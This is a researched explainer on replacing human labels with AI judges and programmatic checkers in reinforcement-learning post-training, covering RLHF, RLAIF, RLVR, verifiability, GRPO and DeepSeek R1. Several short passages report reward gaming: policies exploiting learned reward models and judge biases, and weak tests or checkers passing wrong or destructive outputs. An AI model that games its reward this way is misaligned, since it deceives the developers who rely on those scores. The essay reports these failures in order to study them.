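# AI feedback in place of human labels: which tasks reinforcement learning can cover and where people are still needed

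## What exactly is claimed, and what would be replaced?

Large language models acquire most of their ability by learning to predict the next word in very large collections of text. Developers then train them further, in a phase called post-training, to answer questions, write code and follow instructions rather than just continue text. Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, each output receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes outputs with high rewards more likely. For several years, people supplied the information used to set the reward. Companies paid contractors to read outputs and record a verdict on each, such as "correct", "better than the other" or "7 out of 10". A verdict used for training is called a label, and when people produce the labels, the work is called human annotation.

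Two substitutes, checkers and AI judges, now do part of this work. A checker is a program that scores an output by rule, for instance by comparing its final number with a stored answer. An AI judge is a language model that developers ask to score an output or to choose between two. AI judges cost far less than people. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of his textbook on post-training, Nathan Lambert estimates that as of 2026 one human comparison costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgment from a strong model costs less than a cent.

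Prices like these make it attractive to claim that AI feedback can replace human labels. In the strong form of this claim, people no longer need to label training data for anything a computer can evaluate, because reinforcement learning can use a computed reward or another model's verdict. Developers then need human judgement only for taste, aesthetics and values. In the weak form, people need not label each output where a cheap check exists and developers have reason to trust it. People may still write the questions, stored answers and tests, and audit the results. The weak form does not cover tasks that lack a trusted check.

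The strong wording has no known single author. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, said something close to its second half in a May 2025 conversation with Dwarkesh Patel, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* He said that a correct maths answer or a passed unit test (a small program that runs code on known inputs and checks the results) gives a very clean reward, but that nothing comparable exists for a great essay, which involves taste. He thought AI was more likely to produce Nobel-winning science than a Pulitzer-winning novel because the science has more checkable layers. This was a hedged forecast about which would come first, and he did not say that taste will always need people.

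### What annotators do

The best public account of the work that AI feedback would replace is still an early paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of 40 contractors, whom it chose partly by a screening test. The contractors wrote prompts to start the project, because users of the original GPT-3 seldom typed instructions. They also wrote example answers, called demonstrations, for about 13,000 training prompts and ranked the model's outputs for about 33,000. Finally, they rated the finished models, and the paper's main results rest on those ratings.

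A checker or an AI judge directly replaces only the ranking. Other kinds of automation can write prompts and demonstrations, and Lambert reports that stronger models have largely taken over the demonstrations. But the evidence for that substitution is different, and an argument about rewards does not establish it. Someone must also tell the annotators what to prefer. OpenAI gave its InstructGPT contractors pages of guidance on ranking for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

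### Three loops, two requests

Two requests show what changes between the main training methods. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, Lambert asks for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, which is 77. The other request comes from *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the book, where he shows two models' short poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side and asks which is better.

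In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy, meaning the model in training, writes several answers to each request and an annotator ranks them. For the primes, a careful annotator does the sum and puts 77 above 75; a careless one may go for whichever answer looks more thorough. For the goldfish, the annotator picks the poem he or she likes better, and no calculation could overrule the choice. Developers then fit a reward model to the rankings. This second network gives every output a score *r*, and the fitting makes the scores predict the annotators' choices as well as possible under the formula

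P(annotators prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If poem A scores one point above poem B, the formula gives a 73% chance that annotators prefer A, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Only the difference between scores matters. Reinforcement learning comes next. The policy generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the policy toward higher scores, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

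Reinforcement learning uses a reward that a person, a judge or a checker has supplied, directly or indirectly. It does not label the data itself, although people often say it does. InstructGPT shows how the confusion arises. Ouyang and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning stage on 31,000 prompts "without any human labels", but the scores came from a reward model trained on contractors' rankings. The example also shows that RLHF never required a person to read every output. The substitutes would replace the human comparisons used to train the reward model.

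Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses an AI model instead of people to rank answers and leaves the rest of the training loop mostly unchanged. Anthropic introduced it in December 2022 as part of Constitutional AI, a method built around a list of principles that people wrote. The judge, a language model, receives a request, two answers marked A and B, and a principle from the list, then picks an answer. Early versions compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A and B; now the judge more often writes out its reasoning before choosing. Developers train a reward model on these choices or use the judge's scores directly as the reward. In the statistical terms of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), the probability that an AI prefers A replaces the probability that a person does, and the results depend on how well the first approximates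 the second.

To judge an answer to the primes question, the AI has to work out the sum or recognise a sound derivation, and it can make mistakes, as a human annotator can. It labels the goldfish poem just as readily, but no person has read the poem, and the label may not reflect anyone's taste.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) drops the preference step. The name comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. A function takes the request and the output and returns a fixed reward (10 in *Tülu 3*) if the output is correct and 0 if it is not. For the primes, the program extracts the final number and gives the reward only if it equals 77.

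The method offers very little for the goldfish poem. A program can confirm that the poem has eight lines or contains no capital letters, but a dreadful poem can pass such checks. These constraints are still useful. Of the 29,946 training prompts in *Tülu 3*, half carried a constraint that code could test. Lambert remarks in his lecture that the label for these prompts is free. The other half were maths questions from two existing datasets, each with its correct answer.

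Those attached answers are labels too, and somebody had to supply them, but each can be reused. In trial runs on grade-school maths, Lambert and colleagues drew roughly 100,000 outputs from 7,473 questions, so each stored answer scored about 13 outputs on average and could have scored any number more without further human work. This is the weak form of the claim, in which people supply one label per question instead of one per output.

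### "Computational feedback"

The idea that any computed measure might serve as the reward is older than the name RLVR, and outside language models it is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning. Lambert made the case for language models in 2023, while he was at Hugging Face, in *Beyond human data*, a post for his newsletter Interconnects. He argued that RLAIF had suffered from a confusing launch and proposed a broader name, "reinforcement learning from computational feedback". In his account, an AI judge is just another learned function, and the training algorithm can use any function's output as a score.

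He deliberately chose varied examples: the length of a text, the average colour of an image, the bandwidth used by a communication protocol, the share of unit tests passed by a piece of code. The only case he knew of that fitted the new name was a colleague's experiment, which used a program that detects names and similar details to train a model not to disclose private information. He wanted companies to try the method on whatever metrics they already had, and guessed that nine in ten attempts would fail. He also expected the method to shape the next wave of chat models, because human data was expensive, slow to arrive and hard to buy without the right connections.

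Lambert was right about the importance of computed rewards, though the change took longer than he guessed and covered a narrower range of tasks. By his account, OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) were the first models trained successfully in this way, mainly on maths, code and science. His textbook lists 26 notable reports on reasoning models from 2025 alone, and most of those models were trained partly with reinforcement learning. In a year-end review quoted by Simon Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) the "de facto new major stage" of training. Of the measures Lambert suggested in 2023, which included the average colour of an image, only the unit test became standard.

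Lambert was less accurate about the need for people. His 2023 post described RLAIF as needing no additional training data or human intervention. In his textbook, however, he writes that reasoning models still use large amounts of RLHF, that the leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that AI feedback "will never fully replace human data". The last claim is a prediction, and he concedes that nobody has properly studied what human data adds in finished products. The prediction still carries some weight because he was an early advocate of replacing human labels with AI feedback.

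### A checker is not a judge

The 2023 proposal grouped unit tests and AI judges together, and the strong form of the claim does the same. The grouping doesn't matter to the training algorithm, which uses a numerical reward the same way whatever its source. But it hides most of what people need to know when deciding whether to trust that reward.

A checker applies a rule that a person can read. It errs when the rule does not match the task, for example because the stored answer is wrong, the test suite omits a case, or the program does not recognise "seventy-seven" as 77. An AI judge's verdict comes from trained parameters instead, and although developers can give it instructions, they cannot tell from those instructions what it will decide. Researchers have found that language models are inconsistent evaluators and favour their own outputs. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference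 data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI preference data is low-noise and high-bias. Human annotators err in different directions, so many of their errors cancel out. An AI judge tends to repeat the same error, and a policy in training can learn to trigger it.

The judge, however, can be used on almost any task because it needs no answer key. It can compare two poems, two apologies or two business plans. The checker works only on tasks with explicit rules, and Liu and colleagues add that even there it usually measures a narrow part of quality and misses tone, safety and helpfulness. They conclude that RLVR complements RLHF and does not replace it.

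The format of a score is a poor guide to whether it came from a checker or a judge. Liu and colleagues mention work in which GPT-4o returns a binary reward for whether a medical answer is correct. GPT-4o is a judge there, even though its reward looks like a checker's. The learned recogniser used in the privacy experiment in Lambert's post also counts as a judge, though it is not a chatbot. Combining the two kinds of score can make results noisier than using a checker alone, as Lambert and colleagues found when they added a reward model's scores to the checker's reward for grade-school maths. That was one reward model on one kind of task, but it suggests that computed feedback is not all of one kind.

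The distinction also shows that the strong claim is ambiguous, because "anything a computer can evaluate" can be read in two ways. If it means anything with a checker, the claim is fairly safe for the primes, but it leaves out much more than taste and values, since a summary, a legal memo and an explanation of opportunity cost have no checker either. If it includes anything an AI judge can score, the claim covers the goldfish poem too, and there is no longer a basis for exempting taste. People are tempted to state the claim as if it combined the reliability of checkers with the wider coverage of judges.

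### What has to be tested

Three questions are open, and evidence about one does not settle the others. The first is how much of what people want from language models a checker can evaluate. Early evidence is discouraging for the strong form of the claim. OpenAI's contractors sorted the InstructGPT prompts by use and found that 45.6% asked for generated text, 11.2% asked for brainstorming, and only 2.6% asked questions to be answered from a supplied text. Those prompts came from users of an experimental interface several years ago, before models could do much serious programming, so the proportions may be quite different today.

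Another question is how good the substitute labels are on tasks where only a judge can supply them. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reported that AI feedback performed about as well as human feedback for summarisation and dialogue, which is encouraging, but the limits of that result need a closer look.

The last part is taste and values, which is supposedly left to people. It may be smaller than the strong claim allows, if AI judges can learn what readers like. People may also be needed here for reasons other than a gap in the technology. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own contractors and researchers, and not to broader human values. An AI judge that matched those contractors perfectly would have the same limitation.

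## Which tasks can a machine check?

The strong form of the claim depends on what "anything a computer can evaluate" means, and mathematics has an exact definition. A function is computable if some algorithm gives the right output for every input after a finite number of steps. Mathematicians call a yes-or-no question decidable if such an algorithm exists for it. The definition sets no limit on time or memory, so an algorithm that would run for longer than the age of the universe still counts. An algorithm also counts if nobody has found it yet.

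Whether a task is computable is a poor guide to whether a machine or a person should do it, as four cases show.

### Computable and checkable

No algorithm can tell, for every pair of programs, whether the two always behave alike. If one could, it would also reveal whether any program P ever stops. A programmer could write a second program that runs P silently and then prints 0, and use the algorithm to compare it with a program that prints 0 straight away. The two behave alike if P stops and not otherwise. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it stops. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every question about what programs do, except those with the same answer for all programs.

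People have no general method for deciding whether two programs always give the same output either, so this limit gives them no special role. A programmer who compares two programs tries some inputs, looks for an argument that the outputs must agree, and sometimes gives up. But many particular pairs have known answers. *EquiBench* (2025) tests how well language models understand code, using 2,400 automatically constructed pairs of programs in four languages. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) describes a similar test that applies up to seven changes in a row to a program and creates unequal pairs with subtle edits that break it. The label follows from how the researchers made the pair, so nobody has to solve the general problem.

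Perfect chess is computable, because the rules allow finitely many positions and a program could in principle work backwards from every finished game. But there are more than 10^40 positions, and no computer will get through them, so usually nobody can tell whether a move was perfect. The winner is obvious from the final position, however, and chess programs have learned to play extremely well from results alone.

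Finding the factors of a large number is much harder than checking them. Factoring 8,051 by hand may mean trying a couple of dozen primes before reaching 83 × 97, but checking that answer takes one multiplication. For numbers of several hundred digits, no known method for ordinary computers can find the factors in a practical amount of time, while the multiplication still takes an instant. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that internet security depends on this gap. The same post gives differential equations as another example. A student may have no idea where a textbook's solution came from, but can check it by substituting it into the equation.

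The last case is a reader's verdict on the goldfish poem. There are finitely many possible poems of under a thousand words, so a finite table could hold one reader's verdicts on all of them on a given day, and a program could look up any verdict in it. That reader's taste is therefore computable in the mathematical sense, but this is useless in practice because nobody has the table. Anyone who wants to approximate it has to collect verdicts from the reader, which is human annotation.

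So computability excludes comparing programs, which machines do as well as people, and includes perfect chess and taste, for which no usable checker exists. Training needs a check that is written down, takes little computation and can be trusted. Nobody has written down a rule for judging the poem. Checking for perfect chess takes too much computation, since a training run may need a verdict on millions of outputs. A thin test suite runs quickly but can't be trusted, because it passes bad work. Factoring meets all three requirements.

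A trained model is seldom needed for a task that a short program can already do. Python adds two 900-digit numbers perfectly, and summing the primes below 20 is useful in training mainly as practice in reasoning. The best candidates for reinforcement learning are tasks for which people can write a short checker but not a short solver.

### Wei's law and Karpathy's conditions

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, turned this observation into a forecast. Under his "verifier's law", the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task suitable:

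- Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
- Speed: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
- Scalability: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

Wei argues that these properties speed up learning because they let the training algorithm make many updates that each carry a lot of information. He treats the fifth property as the easiest to do without, because averaging right-or-wrong results over many problems also gives a graded measure.

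His favourite example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them with a program and builds on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. A program can quickly measure the outer hexagon in any proposed arrangement, and smaller is better by definition. The search only has to succeed once, on a problem people want solved, so the method doesn't need to carry over to other problems. Training a general model on maths questions is harder, because the model must later answer questions without an answer key.

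The evidence for the law is suggestive but thin. Wei notes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI systems have solved them. But he also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If researchers rarely measure progress on tasks that are hard to check, benchmarks can't show that progress on those tasks is slower. "Proportional" is also loose, because there is no unit for how verifiable a task is. The law is still a plausible guide to where developers will find training easiest, and most of the reasoning models in the previous section came from maths, code and science.

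Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a shorter list that November in *Verifiability*. His test is whether an AI can practise the task. The environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, meaning that an automated process can score each attempt. He contrasts this with older software, which automated whatever a programmer could specify step by step.

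His first two conditions are about attempting the task, which Wei largely takes for granted. For example, anyone can check objectively, and with nearly no noise, whether a rocket has reached orbit, but each attempt uses up a rocket. Even a perfect check is of little use for reinforcement learning if the policy can only try a few times, unless engineers can build a simulation they trust.

Wei's low-noise criterion helps identify a problem that Karpathy's list can miss. Karpathy counts "amount of time spent watching videos" among the verifiable things on which AI makes rapid progress. A program can measure viewing time, but whether it is a low-noise measure depends on the goal. It is excellent for a company that wants to increase viewing time, but bad for anyone who wants good videos.

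For tasks outside the boundary, Karpathy saw only weaker options, which were to imitate human examples or hope that skills learned elsewhere would carry over. By April 2026 he had added a second factor, the attention of AI companies. He describes it in his *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, which includes a talk transcript that he had a language model clean up. Companies build training environments where they expect to make money, so even a perfectly checkable task may not get one. He also told his interviewer that "almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent", and suggested a council of language-model judges for writing. "Verifiable" then covers AI judges as well as checkers, which is the same ambiguity as in the strong claim.

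### No agreed answer, or no cheap check

A task can lie beyond a checker's reach for two quite different reasons, and the strong claim recognises only one of them.

Sometimes there is no single answer to agree on. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives this a mathematical form. Let X be the request and Y the desired output. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the request, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty which the request removes. The "reliability ceiling" of the task is

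R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

Suppose there are eight equally likely outputs, or three bits of uncertainty, and the request narrows them to two, leaving one bit. R*, the share of uncertainty the request removes, is then 2/3. Majumdar splits the remaining third into a resolvable part and a subjective part. Uncertainty between two diagnoses is resolvable if a blood test would settle which is right. When the choice depends on who reads the answer, the uncertainty is subjective and no further information can remove it.

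Majumdar sorts tasks into three kinds. Formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified code are "fully verifiable". Medical diagnosis and factual questions are "ideally verifiable", because they have a definite answer once someone supplies the missing context. Creative writing and open-ended advice are "unverifiable". The line between the last two kinds is not firm, because he counts a user's style preferences as context that someone could supply. A poem written for a person with known preferences therefore has at least a partial right answer, even though a poem for general readers has none.

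Majumdar's formula leaves out how much computation a task takes. The position fully determines the best move in chess, so perfect chess has no subjective gap, but it is still out of reach. Majumdar also compares benchmark results and finds that the leading models cluster near full marks on some maths tests but well below full marks on most writing tests. This is consistent with a permanent ceiling on writing, but also with Karpathy's simpler explanation that companies have trained less on writing.

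The other reason is that checking can take as much work as doing the task. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) sets subjective tasks aside and divides the rest by whether checking takes less work than doing. Code, calculations and formal proofs take less work to check. Translation doesn't, because a careful reviewer more or less has to translate the text again. The post's other example is a model copying one number from a table in each of a million PDFs. Each number is either right or wrong, but to check one, somebody has to open the file, find the table and read the cell, which is the whole task.

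Some tasks take more effort to check than to do. Wei's examples are an essay whose claims all need checking and a new diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether this diet is good for people would take years.

### Is checking easier than producing?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that checking work is not, in general, easier than producing it. Much of the hope for automatic feedback depends on the common claim that it is. He suggests that computer scientists take this intuition from NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most of them believe that some problems in NP have no fast method of solution. But because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, this doesn't show that checking is easier than solving in general.

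He offers a counterexample. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one line that prints "hello", but Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

People who replied to Wentworth disputed the relevance of the example more than its logic. One critic argued from everyday experience that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it. The critic also said that a client can reject cases that are hard to check. A client who asks for a pile of sand over six inches tall and gets one barely taller than that can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can refuse any program that doesn't obviously halt.

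Wentworth answered that reviewers look good only because nobody expects them to catch every error. More fundamentally, he argued that checking gets hard when the check must work on all possible inputs, including those an adversary chose to fool it. Sending back the doubtful cases is then not enough, because the dangerous ones look fine. He gave the example of secure software, which he considered easier to write than to verify.

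His critic accepted part of this. Showing that a program has no security holes is very hard, but confirming a specific hole is usually easy once someone points it out, if necessary by attacking the program. A second AI system could therefore search for faults and leave people, or a program, to confirm them. Another commenter objected that this isn't enough, because there may be another fault after each repair and the user wants a reason to believe that none remain.

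Other replies proposed that the producer supply evidence for its output. A program can come with a proof that it halts, and the checker can reject any proof that is too hard to follow. Similarly, anyone can multiply two secret primes, but someone who sees only the product has no practical way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. Given the factors, they can check quickly. I think the most useful lesson of the exchange is that how easy an output is to check depends partly on what evidence its producer must supply.

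Whether a check can withstand an adversary matters for training even if no system is trying to deceive, because if the policy happens to produce a bad output that passes the check, reinforcement learning makes such outputs more common.

Many real checks have the weakness that the commenters discussed, in that they can find a fault but can't certify that there is none. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured this weakness by having Qwen3-4B, a small open model, attempt programming problems and comparing the results of the public example tests with whether each program was actually correct. No correct program failed those tests, but among the programs that passed, 20.7% were wrong on one set of problems, 24.0% on another and 64.5% on a third, called TACO.

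The TACO figure is surprising because the tests caught 87.9% of the wrong programs, but correct programs were rare. The two percentages imply that only about 62 of every 1,000 attempts were correct. The tests rejected about 824 of the other 938 and passed 114, so most of the programs that passed were wrong. A check that seems strict can therefore produce positive labels that are mostly wrong on hard problems, the ones developers most want a model to learn from.

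Weaker checks did worse. On logic puzzles, a program that tested only the format and some of the constraints caught 34.8% of the wrong answers. When the model searched its own olympiad maths answers for errors, its rejections were right 95.8% of the time, but it found only 12.5% of the wrong answers. Such checks can still be useful. Xu and colleagues trained the model to avoid rejected answers without rewarding those that passed. Averaged over five benchmarks, the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 46.9% to 52.9%. A standard method that also rewards passes reached 48.9%.

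### Ten tasks

Wei discusses several of the tasks below but doesn't score them on all five of his properties. The scores are therefore judgements, and assume the usual preparation for each task, such as an answer key for web research.

| Task | Usual check | Objective truth | Fast | Scalable | Low noise | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a Sudoku | Program tests rows, columns and boxes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
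| Add two 900-digit numbers | Program adds them again | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Prove a formally stated theorem | Proof assistant tests each step | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Write code for a clear specification | Test suite | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Find an obscure fact on the web | Comparison with a stored answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Write an essay with accurate facts | Fact-checker traces each claim | Mostly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
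| Propose a diet that improves health | Long trial with many people | Mostly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Write a legal memo | Experienced lawyer reads it | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Design a logo | People look at it | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Resolve a moral dilemma | No accepted procedure | No | No | No | No | No |

If the strong claim were right, the table would divide into tasks that machines can check and, below them, matters of taste and values. The logo and the dilemma are low in the table, as the claim predicts, but so are the essay, the diet and the memo. The essay and the diet are there mainly because checking them takes so much time and work. Whether a diet lowers the death rate is a factual question, like whether a program crashes. The diet ranks low because the answer takes years to arrive and a trial has to separate the diet's effect from everything else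 in people's lives.

A program can check parts of a legal memo, such as whether a cited case exists and whether a quotation matches the judgment. A memo could pass both tests and still give the client bad advice, and good lawyers may disagree about whether the advice is bad. Developers can divide such work into a rubric of separate criteria, but most of the criteria still need a person or a model to judge them.

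Being quick to judge doesn't make a task checkable. People react to a logo in a second, faster than many test suites run, but each new logo needs new reactions, and these differ from person to person. The moral dilemma isn't checkable even if moral questions have true answers, as some philosophers believe. Wei defines objective truth as agreement about what good solutions are, and if people cannot agree, a checker has nothing to compare an answer with.

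Even the tasks in the top rows have limits. A proof assistant such as Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Checking can also hold up training if it is slow relative to the other steps. According to *RLVP* (2026), in theorem-proving experiments the expensive graphics processors sat almost idle while ordinary processors checked each step. The delay depends on the workload, and developers can run more checkers in parallel to reduce it.

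Some people expect AI to make the tasks in the middle rows easier to check. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents will carry checklists on which several language models have confirmed that the facts are accurate, the logic is consistent and even that the central idea is novel. He sees this as an extension of programmers' unit tests and mathematicians' use of Lean, but a language model is a judge rather than a checker like those tools. *LLM's Verification Problem* objects that if checking a translation is about as hard as translating, it is unclear how much credibility a second model adds to the first. The objection is strongest where the judge has the same information and weaknesses as the policy. A judge that can open the cited sources has information the writer may not have used, so fact-checking looks more promising than translation.

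### How preparation moves a task up the table

A task's place in the table can change, because people can do some work in advance that makes every later check easier. Wei considers this one of the most important points about verification.

Competition maths is the clearest example. *Rethinking Verifiability* explains that checking a bare answer, such as 204, is almost as hard as solving the problem, because the checker doesn't have the derivation. If the checker has a stored answer from somebody who has already solved the problem, it only has to compare two numbers. The post calls the stored answer "privileged information" because the checker has it during training and the policy never does.

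Reading a stranger's program closely can take as long as writing one, but a good test suite can check it in seconds. Sites that set programming exercises already check answers this way. Preparing materials in advance doesn't always make checking this easy. For the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", Wei remarks that a list of famous players would help, but it would leave out many correct answers, which would still take work to confirm.

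Question writers can also start from the answer. *LakeQA* (2026) describes how this was done for BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult web-research questions. Annotators chose a fact and then added conditions until, as far as they could tell, only that fact met them all. They checked that up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer, and made the question harder if another person could answer it within ten minutes. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean counterpart with 300 verified questions, also asked for questions that were hard to answer by direct search and easy to verify, and prohibited annotators from using language models to write them.

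This method produces questions that are hard to answer and easy to check, but it doesn't work well for questions that ask for everything that fits a description. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) points out that if a complete list is hard for an AI to compile, it is equally hard for annotators to compile one and be sure that nothing is missing. BrowseComp has a milder version of this problem. Its annotators know that their fact fits the conditions, but they would have to search exhaustively to be certain that no other fact does, so an unexpected correct answer would count as wrong.

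Tasks on a computer, such as changing a setting or editing a spreadsheet, have no single answer to store, so developers write a program that inspects the machine afterwards. *UI-Mate* (2026) requires every such program to pass a basic test. If E₀ is the state of the computer at the start, E* is an example of the finished state and R is the reward, then

R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1

The rule catches checkers that reward doing nothing or reject a correct finish, but it isn't sufficient. Suppose the task is to rename a file, and the checker only confirms that no file with the old name remains. The starting state scores 0 and the finished state scores 1, as required, but deleting the file would also score 1. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a second stage that stress-tests each checker against the instruction and repairs it. It automates both stages because writing such tasks by hand is expensive, although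 people still write many of the keys and tests that other projects use.

Answer keys and test suites rely on correct outputs having something in common that a program can recognise. Every correct answer for the sum of the primes below 20 equals 77, and every correct sorting program returns the same list for a given input, however it is written. Keys and tests can therefore score outputs that nobody has seen before. A ten-year diet trial also produces a reliable label, but the label applies to the diet that people ate, and developers can learn much less from it about the next diet a model proposes. Similarly, they can learn very little about a third logo from a client's choice between two others.

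## How does training on a computed check work, and what does it achieve?

One widely used algorithm for RLVR is group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train the reasoning models described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward an answer will earn. GRPO does not use this network and instead compares each answer with other answers to the same question.

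### One update, worked through

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the question about the primes below 20. Two of them give 77. Some of the others leave out 2 and give 75, and some count 1 as a prime and give 78. The checker compares each final number with the stored answer and returns a reward of 1 for 77 and 0 for anything else. The mean reward of the group is therefore 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around the mean, is 0.433. GRPO gives each answer an advantage:

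advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the words of correct answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

Every word in an answer gets the same advantage. A correct answer may contain useless steps, and the update makes them more likely along with the step that solved the problem. Useful steps should still turn up more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, so the errors tend to cancel out over many groups.

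Clipping keeps the policy from changing too fast by limiting how much one update can gain from changing a word's probability. With a limit of 20%, for example, the update gains nothing more from raising the probability of a word in a correct answer once that word is 1.2 times as likely as before. A penalty for drifting far from a reference copy of the model serves the same purpose.

If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. A policy that solves a question half the time will produce a mix of correct and wrong answers in more than 99% of groups. If it solves the question 1% or 99% of the time, only about 8% of groups will be mixed. Developers therefore have to match the difficulty of the questions to the model, and keep doing so as the model improves. *Mechanistically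 Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compared training sets at an equal budget of sampled answers, and medium-difficulty problems gave the best average over five maths benchmarks for all three models.

### Four kinds of checker

The simplest checker compares a final answer with a key. DeepSeek used this for maths problems and for multiple-choice science questions. The policy has to put its answer in an agreed place, such as a box, so that the program can find it. A lucky guess earns the same reward as a reasoned answer, and the science questions had only four to eight options, so a random guess would have earned the reward at least an eighth of the time.

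For code, the checker runs a test suite. DeepSeek's programming tasks included contest problems with hidden tests and real bugs from GitHub. Contest sites don't always publish their tests, so for 7,655 problems DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generate test inputs. It used correct contest submissions to throw out invalid tests, then kept the tests that exposed faults in incorrect submissions. The tests were automatic, but their quality depended on having submissions that somebody had already marked right or wrong.

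A proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof without a stored answer, so developers only have to supply the statement to prove. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because it is hard to tell whether a proof written in ordinary prose is correct.

The last kind of checker takes its score from the rules of a game or the state of a simulator. In the 24 game, for example, the player combines four numbers to make 24, and a program can evaluate any expression the player proposes. *REASONING GYM* (2025) offers many such puzzles and games. Its training runs gave a reward of 1.0 for a correct answer and a further 0.2 for the right format, and rewards rose sharply at the start because the models learned the format first. An early rise in reward may therefore be very weak evidence of better reasoning.

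### Three systems and the human work behind them

*Tülu 3* introduced RLVR as the last of several training stages. Before that, the developers trained the model on example answers and then on comparisons between its own answers and those of other models. The finished models outperformed open models of the same size and some small commercial ones, including GPT-4o mini, but these results don't show how much of the lead came from RLVR. The answers to the maths questions came from existing datasets.

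DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner test because DeepSeek skipped the earlier stages and applied GRPO directly to a base model, which had only learned to predict text. The reward combined correctness with a small requirement to mark where the reasoning started and ended. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models here because it had found that policies learn to exploit them in long training runs.

At each of 10,400 steps, the policy wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and a program scored all of the answers, about 5.3 million in total. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. When DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers, the score was 86.7%. Both scores are well above the average human competitor's. The policy also began to write much longer answers,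 in which it checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had shown it examples of this.

The checker still relied mostly on material that people had made. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data contained about 80,000 questions in maths, programming, science and logic, many of them from exams, contests and the web. R1-Zero was given no example answers in post-training, but its base model had already been trained on plenty of reasoning. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model's training data included a great deal of mathematical text and code, as well as web pages containing answers generated by OpenAI's models.

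R1-Zero was also unpleasant to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one answer. To make R1, the version intended for users, DeepSeek had human annotators rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more data in the same way, and people checked the results. Later stages added about 800,000 example answers and a second round of reinforcement learning, in which automated checkers scored answers to reasoning questions and two reward models scored responses to general requests.

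The scores at each stage show how these additions changed the model. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard are tests in which an AI judge compares answers to general requests.

| Version | What DeepSeek had added | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces percentile | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Only reinforcement learning with checkers | 77.9 | 80.4 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | Base model trained on readable examples instead | 59.0 | 84.5 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
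| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with checkers | 74.0 | 90.5 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | About 800,000 example answers | 78.1 | 92.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
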